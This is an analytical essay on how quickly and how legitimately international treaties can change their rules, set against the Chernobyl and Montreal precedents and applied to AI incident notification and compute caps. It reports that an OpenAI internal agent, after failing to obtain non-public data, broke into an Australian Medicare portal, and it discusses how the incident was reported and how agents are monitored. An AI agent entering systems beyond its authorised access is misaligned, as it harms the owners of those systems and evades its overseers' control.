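Evidence about whether people believe an international body is legitimate comes largely from survey experiments. Researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of a body and then ask how legitimate they think it is. Because the assignment is random, any difference in the answers beyond random variation should come from the descriptions.

The closest test of a procedure like Montreal's was a survey about climate policy. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding*, surveyed 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Some of the arrangements described to participants gave the international level more power, by letting states decide by majority or by applying international decisions automatically within each country. On average, neither feature had a statistically significant effect on how legitimate people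 thought the arrangement was, even though participants understood that more international authority meant less control for their own country. Their judgments of legitimacy depended more on how well they thought the procedures and policies worked in general.

This is good evidence against a large, automatic public reaction to majority voting, but it does not rule out a small one. If half of 1,600 people read one description and half read another, the margin of error for the difference is about a tenth of a standard deviation. An average can also hide opposite reactions, because some people may like international authority for the same reason others dislike it. Climate policy in two rich countries may also be a poor guide to other subjects and places.

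In *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN Security Council, the UN climate convention and the International Monetary Fund. Their experiment tested three qualities of both procedure and performance: democratic (giving affected people a voice), technocratic (making good use of knowledge and solving problems) and fair (treating those affected impartially).

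All three qualities affected people's views, whether applied to how a body worked or to what it achieved. The widest range of features mattered for the International Monetary Fund, a narrower range for the Security Council and the narrowest for the climate convention. Better procedures may therefore increase public support less for environmental treaties than for economic bodies.

These results do not show that good performance makes up for poor procedure. Suppose people rate a body from 0 to 10, and that secrecy lowers its rating by 1 while success raises it by 1.5. If the effects add up, a secretive but successful body gains 0.5. But people may doubt a secretive body's claims of success. If they discount those claims by two-thirds, success adds only 0.5 and the body loses 0.5 overall. An experiment would have to test every combination of secrecy and success to find out which happens.

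Earlier studies that Dellmuth and her colleagues review also have mixed results. Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that people saw environmental bodies as more legitimate when they involved civil society groups. Tana Johnson found that organisations lost perceived legitimacy when they gave major states, such as the United States and Russia, a special say. Her finding counts against decisions by a small council with vetoes, but not against a vote of all parties. Martin Edwards, by contrast, found that people judged the World Trade Organization, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank mainly by what they thought these bodies did for their own country's economy.

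Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, ran a survey experiment on more than 42,000 people. They found more support for a world government when they described it as democratic and limited to global problems. This suggests that opposition to international authority depends on the kind of authority people have in mind. The study is only indirect evidence about treaty adjustments, because a world government is a much bigger proposal than a treaty meeting that changes a limit.

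No participant in these experiments had to live with the consequences of a decision. Someone who accepts majority voting in a questionnaire may feel differently when a vote abroad closes the factory where she works. Opponents in a real dispute would also campaign against the procedure, as the American government did against the health amendments.

### What haste removes

Time pressure makes it harder to meet the standards that Buchanan and Keohane propose, because ministries have less time to consult the companies, scientists and local authorities that will have to carry out a rule. This reduces participation, and it also makes mistakes easier to miss, since these groups often notice them. Longer consultation might have caught the gap in Article 4 of the notification convention.

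Fast negotiation hurts small delegations the most. Suppose a four-week conference divides into four working groups that meet at the same time. A country with eight experts can send two to each group, while a country with two experts must miss at least two groups. Although both countries would have the same formal rights under either timetable, a four-month conference could hold the groups in turn, so the smaller delegation could attend them all.

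Public debate also takes time, because journalists have to find out what governments are proposing, and opposition parties and campaigners have to form a view. In 1986, the General Conference adopted the two drafts six weeks after the experts had agreed on them. Fewer people had a chance to influence the text than in an ordinary negotiation, although widespread alarm about Chernobyl put governments under public pressure to act.

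Much of this work can be done before the emergency, as it was with the IAEA's guidelines. Governments that prepare texts in advance give up less scrutiny when they have to move quickly, as long as the prepared text covers the accident that happens.

Reviewing a rule after adoption can restore some of the legitimacy lost by making it quickly. Governments can publish their reasons, invite criticism and correct mistakes. But people who missed the first negotiation have to change an existing rule, which is harder than influencing a draft. By then, other countries may have passed laws to carry out the rule, and companies may have bought equipment to comply with it.

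An expiry date shifts the task of finding a majority from a rule's opponents to its supporters. Suppose a treaty has 100 parties and requires 67 votes to adopt, renew or repeal a rule. Seventy parties vote for a rule in an emergency, but three years later only 50 still support it and the other 50 want it repealed. Each side is 17 votes short, so the rule stays if it has no expiry date and lapses if it expires after three years. Expiry makes it harder for a rule to outlive its support, but it also lets 34 parties end a good rule by refusing to renew it, or demand concessions for keeping it.

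Governments could also make a fast decision temporary and require ratification for anything permanent. The parties might set a limit for two years, after which it would bind only those that had ratified it. Parliaments would then have some experience of how the limit worked when they voted. This suits decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a reporting duty, but is less useful if the temporary limit forces a company to demolish a plant, which a later vote against ratification could not undo.

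### When emergency powers become permanent

International organisations sometimes take on new powers in a crisis because their ordinary rules seem too slow. In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen uses six cases from the Security Council, the World Health Organization and the European Union to examine what happens to these powers afterwards. He finds that some become a normal part of the organisation, which he calls a ratchet effect. In other cases, which he calls rollback, a backlash leads states or the organisation to reverse or contain the powers.

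His explanation is proportionality, meaning whether a power goes no further than the emergency requires. A power tends to last if its defenders can argue convincingly that it was proportionate, and to shrink if its critics can argue convincingly that it was not. He concludes that this explanation fits all six cases better than those based on the organisation's design or on which states have the most power within it.

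The WHO's fast decisions have been both accepted and challenged. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, it advised people not to travel to affected places, although its regulations gave it no clear authority to do this. Two years later, member states added the power to issue such recommendations when they revised the International Health Regulations. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, critics attacked the WHO for keeping secret the names of the experts who advised it on declaring an emergency. The WHO kept its power to declare emergencies but later published its emergency advisers' names.

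The theory also explains a difference between the Security Council's sanctions lists and its weapons resolution, Resolution 1540. Critics of the lists could point to named people, such as Youssef Nada, whom the Council had treated unfairly, and the Council eventually accepted an Ombudsperson. Resolution 1540 placed general duties on governments, so its critics had no comparable victim to point to, and the Council has kept renewing the resolution's committee.

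Arguments were probably not the only cause. European courts could also stop governments from applying the sanctions, which gave the critics leverage as well as a good case. Knowing who won also makes it hard to judge how convincing an argument was. Six cases are enough to identify a pattern but not to predict what will happen to the next emergency power.

If Kreuder-Sonnen is right, an expiry date gives critics an occasion to object, but to make their case they also need evidence about how the organisation has used the power, what burdens this imposed and whether a milder measure would have worked. A treaty could require the organisation to publish this evidence before each renewal vote.

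### How the two precedents compare

The Chernobyl conventions and the Montreal adjustments saved time in very different ways. The table rates each against six tests drawn from the debate about legitimacy. The ratings are judgements based mainly on documented facts about the two procedures.

| Test | Chernobyl conventions | Montreal adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | Partial: experts from 62 states wrote the drafts, and the IAEA's General Conference adopted them | Strong: every party may attend and vote |
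| Notice | Partial: two months before the talks and six weeks between the drafts and adoption | Strong: six months before the meeting and usually another six before the limit binds |
| Reasons | Partial: governments recorded their views, but the text left its main threshold undefined | Fairly strong: expert panels assess the evidence, but the parties need not follow them |
| Ability to refuse | Strong: no state is bound unless it joins | Weak: a party must persuade others to block the change or leave the treaty |
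| Results | Unclear: the system exists, but its effect is hard to measure | Strong: use of the chemicals has almost ended, for several reasons |
| Correction | Weak: an amendment binds only the parties that accept it | Strong: one decision changes the limit for every party |

At least 70 of the 132 states that are now parties to the notification convention had no expert of their own at the 1986 talks, though some of them did not yet exist. The Montreal Protocol has a similar problem. Only 54 parties attended the London meeting of 1990, and governments that joined later had to accept what those parties had decided, although they could see the limits before joining.

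The effects of the 1986 nuclear accident conventions are unclear because serious accidents are rare and nobody can count the warnings that governments would have sent without the conventions. Scientists can measure both ozone-depleting chemicals and the ozone layer's recovery, but the adjustment procedure is only partly responsible for that recovery.

Adding up the ratings would be a mistake, because some tests matter more when a state cannot refuse. Six weeks was a short time to consider the Chernobyl drafts, but a government that wanted longer could wait, as Algeria did for 17 years. A party to the Montreal Protocol has no such choice, so it depends much more on receiving early notice, seeing the evidence and being able to reopen a bad decision.

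By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the Montreal adjustments have the better claim to legitimacy as a way of updating rules. They provide a large benefit, draw on public evidence and have changed in response to experience, as in 2018, when the parties loosened a limit. Their main shortcoming is that no country has to reaffirm its consent at fixed intervals, which Buchanan and Keohane suggest as one way to keep consent current. Someone who believes that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted would reject the procedure even if it rated highly on the other five tests.

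### What a lack of protest can prove

The records show who attended, when governments received proposals and how they adopted many of the texts. For the Chernobyl conventions, they also include clear objections, such as Argentina's to the terms for entry into force and Luxembourg's about who pays for help. Every party then took a formal step to join, which is direct evidence of acceptance by its government, though not necessarily by its public.

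The Montreal evidence is more indirect. Governments appear never to have voted on an adjustment, and no party is known to have rejected one because it disputed the majority's right to decide. Governments may have stayed silent because they regard the procedure as legitimate, but also because they agree with the limit, fear losing trade or aid, or find that complying costs too little to justify a dispute. A government that had already stopped using a chemical would have had no reason to protest against a ban, whatever it thought of the voting rule.

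Some of the evidence for acceptance is stronger than the absence of objections. Nearly 200 governments joined a treaty whose text contains the adjustment clause, and the US Congress chose to write future adjustments into the Clean Air Act. When the parties rewrote the voting rule in 1990, they kept the procedure and changed only the majorities it required. These were deliberate acts by people who could have limited the procedure or tried to remove it.

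Other evidence suggests that governments accept the procedure only within limits. The US Congress later declined to accept stricter deadlines for methyl bromide in advance, and few other environmental treaties have a similar clause. If the Montreal Protocol had convinced governments that such votes are legitimate in general, they would probably have included the rule in more treaties.

Public acceptance is even harder to establish. The German and American experiment makes it plausible that most people would tolerate such a procedure, but it was about climate policy, and few people probably know how the ozone treaty changes its limits. A better test would be a contested adjustment that placed a heavy burden on one country. If that country lost the vote and complied, its ministers' explanation to voters would show whether they defended the majority's right to decide or only argued that disobeying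 would do too much harm.

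## A notification treaty for AI incidents

The 1986 notification convention raises fewer objections than the Montreal Protocol's adjustments because it binds only the states that join it. An AI version would require a government to warn other countries when an AI system under its jurisdiction malfunctions in a way that could harm them. Others have already tried to copy the 1986 text. Watanabe notes that by 1987 the UN Environment Programme had proposed similar conventions for chemical accidents. European governments adopted a treaty on industrial accidents in 1992, but it took eight years to enter into force.

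No government appears to have published a draft notification treaty for AI incidents. In September 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, met in Venice and called for agreements among national AI safety authorities that would cover incident reporting. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, was more specific in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, which covers a planned link between the American and Chinese governments. He said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

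### What the treaty would have to settle

The experts differ on which incidents should trigger a notice. Triolo suggests unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is easier to apply, because a company can often see from its records whether an agent got into a system. But it could produce a great many notices. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

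Another Brookings researcher, Melanie Sisson, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A treaty on the 1986 model suits accidents better, since a government that has ordered an attack will not report it.

The 1986 rule that the state with jurisdiction or control must give the warning is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a reactor. Suppose a company in country A rents servers in country B, and its agent, working for a customer in country C, breaks into a hospital network in country D. Countries A, B and C could each claim that another should give the warning. The treaty could assign the duty to A, because the company there is the most likely to have the records. That would not help with models that anyone can download and run, because the developer may never learn what they did.

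Article 7 of the convention, in the text published by the Centre for International Law, requires every party to name a contact point that is available at all times, and an AI treaty could do the same. It could also keep the convention's requirement to give the first warning "forthwith", but it would need to specify more carefully who is told first. A warning about a flaw in a computer system can help attackers if it leaks before the flaw is repaired, so the affected state should receive the details before other countries do.

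The 1986 list of required information would be fairly easy to adapt. A government could report when the incident happened, which model was involved, what task it had, which systems it reached, what it copied or changed, and whether it still had access. Under Article 6, the reporting state must also answer follow-up questions promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable. None of this would require a company to reveal how it built the model.

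A notification treaty would probably leave reporting of incidents with military systems voluntary, as was done for nuclear weapons accidents in 1986. The closest AI precedent is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) calls it the first binding international AI treaty, but finds that its exemptions for national security uses and private-sector regulation will probably make it less effective. A notification treaty could still work with a national security exemption, though with a serious gap, but it could hardly work if it left out private companies.

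### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, OpenAI assigned research on medical spending to an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The dates up to 19 September come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages that a minister tabled in parliament. The last date comes from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

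| Australian date, 2026 | Step | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, and the agency takes the portal offline | 88 |
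| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public | 97 |

If an AI version of the 1986 convention had already bound Australia and the United States, the United States would have had to warn Australia, because OpenAI is an American company. But the convention requires a state to send only the data "then available" to it, and nothing in the published timeline indicates that the American government knew about the breach before Australia did. A duty on states alone would therefore probably have changed nothing before 10 September. At Chernobyl, by contrast, the Soviet state ran the plant, so the party with the duty to report also had the information.

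The result would have been different if American law had required companies to report incidents. If OpenAI had been given 72 hours after 12 August to tell its own government, and the government another 24 hours to tell Australia, the warning would have arrived by 16 August, 25 days earlier. A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach unless companies also had to monitor their agents. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the Australian inquiry that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that this monitoring allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

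Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first, and had since learned that it was better to send partial information. The 1986 convention already separates a quick first warning from the details that follow. Its contact points would also have helped, because OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tips from the public, where the email went unnoticed for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

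The threshold might still have prevented a notification. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for its minister said it had no regulatory implications, though Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the situation "obviously unacceptable". If the victim's own staff thought the impact was low, American officials could have decided in good faith that the breach was not significant for another country. In that case, they probably would not have had to report it under Chan's trigger, although they would have under Triolo's.

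### Rules that could serve as a first draft

For AI, the nearest equivalents of the IAEA's earlier guidelines are national and regional laws that make companies report to an authority.

| Rule | Who must report, and to whom | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code suggests 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Applies since August 2025 |
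| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to a state office | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Australia's planned law | AI companies, to the Australian government | "Rapidly", with no published number of hours | Bill planned for 2027 |

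These laws require the company to report incidents, which was the step missing in the Medicare case. But the American laws do not require the authority to warn an affected foreign government, and the EU mainly requires reports to its own institutions. The breach would probably also have fallen outside the laws' definitions. Most of California's categories of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophic risk. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to people, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. An agent reading program files on a statistics server does not clearly fit any of these.

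In response to its own case, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), one recommendation is to consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a system does something its operators did not intend. Another suggests ways to encourage companies to report near misses. Albanese also promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties. But enforcing an Australian law against a company whose staff and records are mostly in California may require American help, which a treaty could provide.

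The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has worked on common terms for AI incidents. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event that leads to harm, and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly do so. In 2025 it published a voluntary reporting framework with 29 criteria, such as the type of harm and the system's task. Negotiators could take much of the treaty's information clause from this list. But the OECD's work could not settle the threshold for notification, and China is not a member.

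### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have come closest to an arrangement between governments. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that their officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026. On 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The next exchange was due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

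On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that talks in Shenzhen would include sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that, a week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

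Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that week and discussed AI. Bessent's main announcement afterwards was that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is open.

The channel could still test how two rivals handle warnings about AI. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. Even a working channel would not have helped Australia, which would need a similar arrangement with the United States. Ten countries would need 45 separate arrangements to connect every pair, while a single treaty could cover them all.

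### Secrecy and silent states

A company may fear that a warning will lead to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets, and a government may not want a rival to know that one of its laboratories has lost control of a model. Confidential notices can reduce the commercial risk. The Australian review suggests protecting companies that report. Existing rules already do this for cyberattacks by limiting how agencies may use what companies tell them. But the review also suggests that officials consider a criminal offence for AI companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A company that might face prosecution has a reason to consult its lawyers before it reports, so the law would have to make clear whether a prompt report could count against it. The rivalry between governments is harder to address. Triolo thinks the durability of the American–Chinese channel depends on how well it protects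 sensitive information.

A vague threshold is easier to fix than secrecy, because negotiators can list events instead of defining "significant". The treaty could require a state to give notice whenever an agent run by one of its companies enters another government's computers without permission. The list could also include any incident with possible effects abroad that makes a company halt a training run, much as Austria, Italy and Switzerland wanted emergency measures at home to trigger a nuclear warning. Companies know when they have halted a run, but this rule might discourage them from halting one. The list would also go out of date as agents gain new abilities, so the parties would need a way to revise it.

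No AI organisation has the IAEA's standing. Existing AI safety institutes could receive warnings and keep a list of contacts, because passing on a message takes little authority. But the IAEA also had decades of technical experience, staff who could draft a treaty, and both superpowers as members. A small group of countries could begin without such a body, but a worldwide treaty would probably take longer to negotiate than the Chernobyl conventions did.

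The most serious difficulty is that an AI incident may leave nothing for other countries to detect. Swedish instruments detected the radiation from Chernobyl within two days, whereas Australian systems missed the Medicare breach for 83 days. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Suppose the embarrassment of admitting an incident does a government 10 units of harm, and being caught hiding one does it 40. The government then does better by staying silent whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. The chance was far above that level for Chernobyl but may have been far below it for the Medicare breach.

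Victims can find some intrusions in their own records if they know what to look for. After OpenAI's email, Services Australia checked its logs to see whether the agent had done more than the company admitted. Searching without a tip is far more expensive. OpenAI said it was spending over 500,000 dollars a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents, even with access to its own agents' records. Independent inspectors inside AI companies, or legal protection for employees who report incidents, would make it riskier for companies to stay silent about them.

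The 1986 convention sets a modest precedent for helping exposed states. Under Article 8, a party that has no nuclear activities and borders a non-party with an active nuclear programme can ask the IAEA to study setting up a radiation monitoring system for it. An AI treaty could similarly fund better intrusion detection in countries that have no large AI companies. It would not have to limit this help to neighbours, because an AI agent can reach any country with an internet connection.

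## AI limits that could be changed without new ratification

A treaty could limit how powerful an AI system anyone may build, instead of relying on warnings after something has gone wrong. But developers keep learning to build better systems with the same resources, so a fixed limit would soon be out of date. Researchers and campaigners have therefore drafted treaties whose limits could change without new ratification, in one case within about a day.

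Most of these drafts limit training compute, the amount of calculation done while a model learns from data. Developers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training a leading model in 2025 took more than 10²⁴ (a million billion billion) FLOP.

### Revision clauses in the drafts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone built artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) with methods like today's, it would kill everyone. The book's website offers a draft treaty to prevent this. The introduction, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describes the draft as an illustration by people who are not well versed in international law.

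Article III of the draft sets up an agency with a fifteen-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five seats but have no veto, and the parties elect the other ten members. The agency's director-general proposes changes to technical definitions and methods, including the compute limits. If the council doesn't reach consensus within 24 hours, it votes. Ten members are enough to hold a vote, and a simple majority of those voting decides, so six governments could change a limit for every party. If delay would create a security risk, the director-general can change a limit immediately for thirty days without waiting for a vote.

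Other changes are harder to make. Under *Article XIV*, a proposal that the council recommends passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. This resembles the procedure for the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, except that a rejected proposal does not go to a conference of all parties. Amendments to the main body need every party's acceptance, and the article does not make clear which proposals can use the 90-day rule. A majority of the council can redraw the boundary of banned research, so the easiest procedure also covers some of the most important questions. Before joining, a state could calculate the worst result of a vote on a cap that must stay between 5 and 10 tonnes, but not of a vote on this boundary.

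In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose giving this power to two governments instead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The proposed council would begin with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. Together they could amend even the main articles for all parties. Other governments could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The director-general could still make changes, but these would lapse after thirty days unless both states approved them.

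Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires written approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². The ban would have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has the same limits. In a conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today, but concede that the political will does not exist.

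*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a milder plan, in which crossing a threshold triggers inspections and tests instead of a ban. If national AI safety institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. The institutes would also set and revise the threshold, so a state that joined would be consenting in advance to a figure not yet chosen. The plan gives no starting number and no rule for settling disagreements between the institutes.

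The other proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The lowest is in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that sets one threshold for regulating AI systems and another for banning them. Its parties would meet at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who study compute thresholds, think revisions might be necessary every couple of months.

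Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a five-year agreement that creates an organisation to propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions within the five years, they may extend the agreement for two years or let it end. None of the arms control and environmental treaties he surveyed specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty.

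### How quickly a compute limit would age

Under the Montreal Protocol's default periods, turning a proposal into a binding limit takes at least a year. AI can change a great deal in that time. METR, an American research organisation, ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person and tests which ones AI models can complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80 percent of the time was doubling about every four months. At that pace, the tasks would become eight times as long in a year.

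METR considers its measurements of the longest tasks unreliable, and a model that can do tasks eight times as long is not necessarily eight times as dangerous. If task length doubled every seven months, it would grow about 3.3-fold in a year.

Growth in task length also overstates how quickly a compute limit would become outdated. Models improve partly because companies use more computing power, which the limit would prevent, but better algorithms would still weaken it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. At that rate, a developer that stayed within a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could, after a year, build a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

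The table applies both rates to several procedures. The 90 days in the third row start when the council recommends the change.

| Procedure | Time before the change binds | Increase in task length | Increase in what the same compute can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol's default periods | 12 months | 8 times | 3 times |
| Three months' notice, then a three-month wait | 6 months | 2.8 times | 1.7 times |
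| Ninety days without a rejection | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Vote by the council in the book's draft | About a day | Almost none | Almost none |

Halving the waiting periods would remove much of the problem, but would give ministries and parliaments less time to examine each proposal. The shorter review time would matter less if national laws already accepted future limits within a range.

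Agreeing on a schedule in advance would save more time. Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2030 and cuts it to a third every year, reaching about 3.7 × 10²² in 2033. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as expected, the limit stays equally strict without a vote. If they become five times as efficient each year instead, the 2033 limit is 4.6 times too loose, and the parties have to correct only that error. With no schedule and no vote, the limit would be 125 times too loose.

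A schedule can't account for a sudden breakthrough. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. Emergency powers like the director-general's would be useful in such a case, and would also prevent a rush to train models before a lower limit took effect. A treaty with a notice period could prevent the same rush by applying the proposed limit to new training runs until the parties had voted.

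But faster voting cannot keep a compute limit workable indefinitely. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. If that threshold also had to fall by two-thirds each year, it would be about five H100s after one year and about a fifth of an H100 after four. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so inspectors would then have to monitor some home computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on better algorithms. A ban on certain research is much harder to define than a limit on FLOP, and much harder to adjust by changing a number.

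### How AI compares with the ozone problem

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could measure the chemicals it limits and detect violations. They also had regular assessments, substitutes for the chemicals, few producers to regulate and reasons to comply. A treaty limiting AI would have some of these advantages.

A developer can estimate a training run's compute before it starts, and larger runs tend to produce more capable models. But there is no agreed figure for the harm done by a unit of compute, whereas the ozone treaty has one for a tonne of each chemical. Two runs of the same size can also produce very different models. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can predict those with confidence before training.

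The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025 with contributions from 33 countries, provides some basis for common assessments. The tests behind such assessments are less dependable. Scholefield and colleagues note that changing the wording of a question can significantly alter a model's score, and that the UK institute has said tests cannot certify that a system is safe. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither Washington nor Beijing has an institution with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. The parties could still vote, but a government that lost could reasonably dispute the evidence.

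The small number of producers is a real similarity. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* argues that the relevant companies in the United States and China are still few and close to their governments. When Washington used tariffs and export controls to try to move American business out of China, most firms found ways around them, but no comparable network of subsidiaries and export routes has formed around training AI models. Most AI chips also come from Taiwan. But by mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The number of possible producers would also grow as the necessary compute fell.

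The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. CFC makers could sell replacements that did the same job. Under the MIRI draft, AI companies could keep using existing models and apply for exceptions for products such as self-driving cars and medical technology. That would protect part of their business, but these products would not replace the more capable general models they want to build. A closer equivalent would be a new kind of AI with a mathematical proof of its safety, but Finke writes that many people in the industry treat this as unachievable.

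Large training runs are fairly hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Satellites and electricity records can help inspectors find data centres, but they do not show what the chips are doing. By contrast, scientists could detect illegal production of ozone-depleting chemicals by measuring the air. Scholefield and colleagues say that chips that can report their own location and activity need more research. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building AI agents that obey the text of a treaty. This might make some agreements easier to reach, but a government with a secret project would be unlikely to use such agents.

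The drafts give most countries something to gain. MIRI's draft would deny non-parties the chips and factories needed for advanced AI, and Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and shared benefits the most promising incentives. It is harder to say what the United States and China would gain by complying. Suppose a government values secretly building superintelligence at 10 if it goes well and −100 if it goes badly, and values complying at 0. It would expect to gain by cheating if it put the chance of disaster below about 9 percent. At 5 percent, its expected gain would be 4.5. At 15 percent, it would expect to lose 6.5 and would comply without any threat of punishment.

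The two governments could therefore face different problems under the same treaty. A government that greatly fears superintelligence mainly needs to know that the other will stop, as in Helfer's stag hunt. A government that thinks it can control the technology has a reason to cheat even if the other stops, as in a prisoners' dilemma. Better evidence of danger could change that government's view and remove its reason to cheat, but a faster voting procedure could not.

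Because compute can be counted and few companies make the chips, governments could write a limit and change it quickly. But they would still need a reason to obey it, and AI has only partial equivalents of the substitutes, trade restrictions and fund that gave governments a reason to comply with the ozone treaty. The adjustment procedure therefore seems better suited to a threshold that triggers testing than to a ban, since testing costs a developer far less. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* argues, however, that evaluations before release fall far short of what the danger requires.

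### Who would vote

The Montreal Protocol requires two-thirds of all votes and a majority in each of two groups to adjust its limits. An AI treaty could put the United States and China in one group and everyone else in the other. Each of the two would then have a veto, because a majority of two is two. If the treaty added seven other countries with AI industries to that group, five of the seven would be a majority of the nine and could outvote both the United States and China. Those two would then have much less reason to join.

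The table compares four rules for a treaty with 100 parties. For the last row, suppose the United States has 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, China has 20 percent and the other parties share the rest.

| Voting rule | Can the United States block a change alone? | Can China? | Power of the other parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the council in the book's draft | No | No | They hold 13 of the 15 seats |
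| Agreement of both states, as Scher and colleagues propose | Yes | Yes | They can only recommend changes |
| Double majority, with the United States and China as one group | Yes | Yes | Any 34 of them can block a change |
| Two-thirds of the parties, with at least half of all computing power | Yes | No | Any 34 of them can block a change |

The last rule adapts the ozone treaty's original voting rule, which counted countries' consumption of the chemicals. China would be unlikely to accept it. The double majority looks the most acceptable to both powers and still gives other countries some influence, but it could prevent the limit from being changed.

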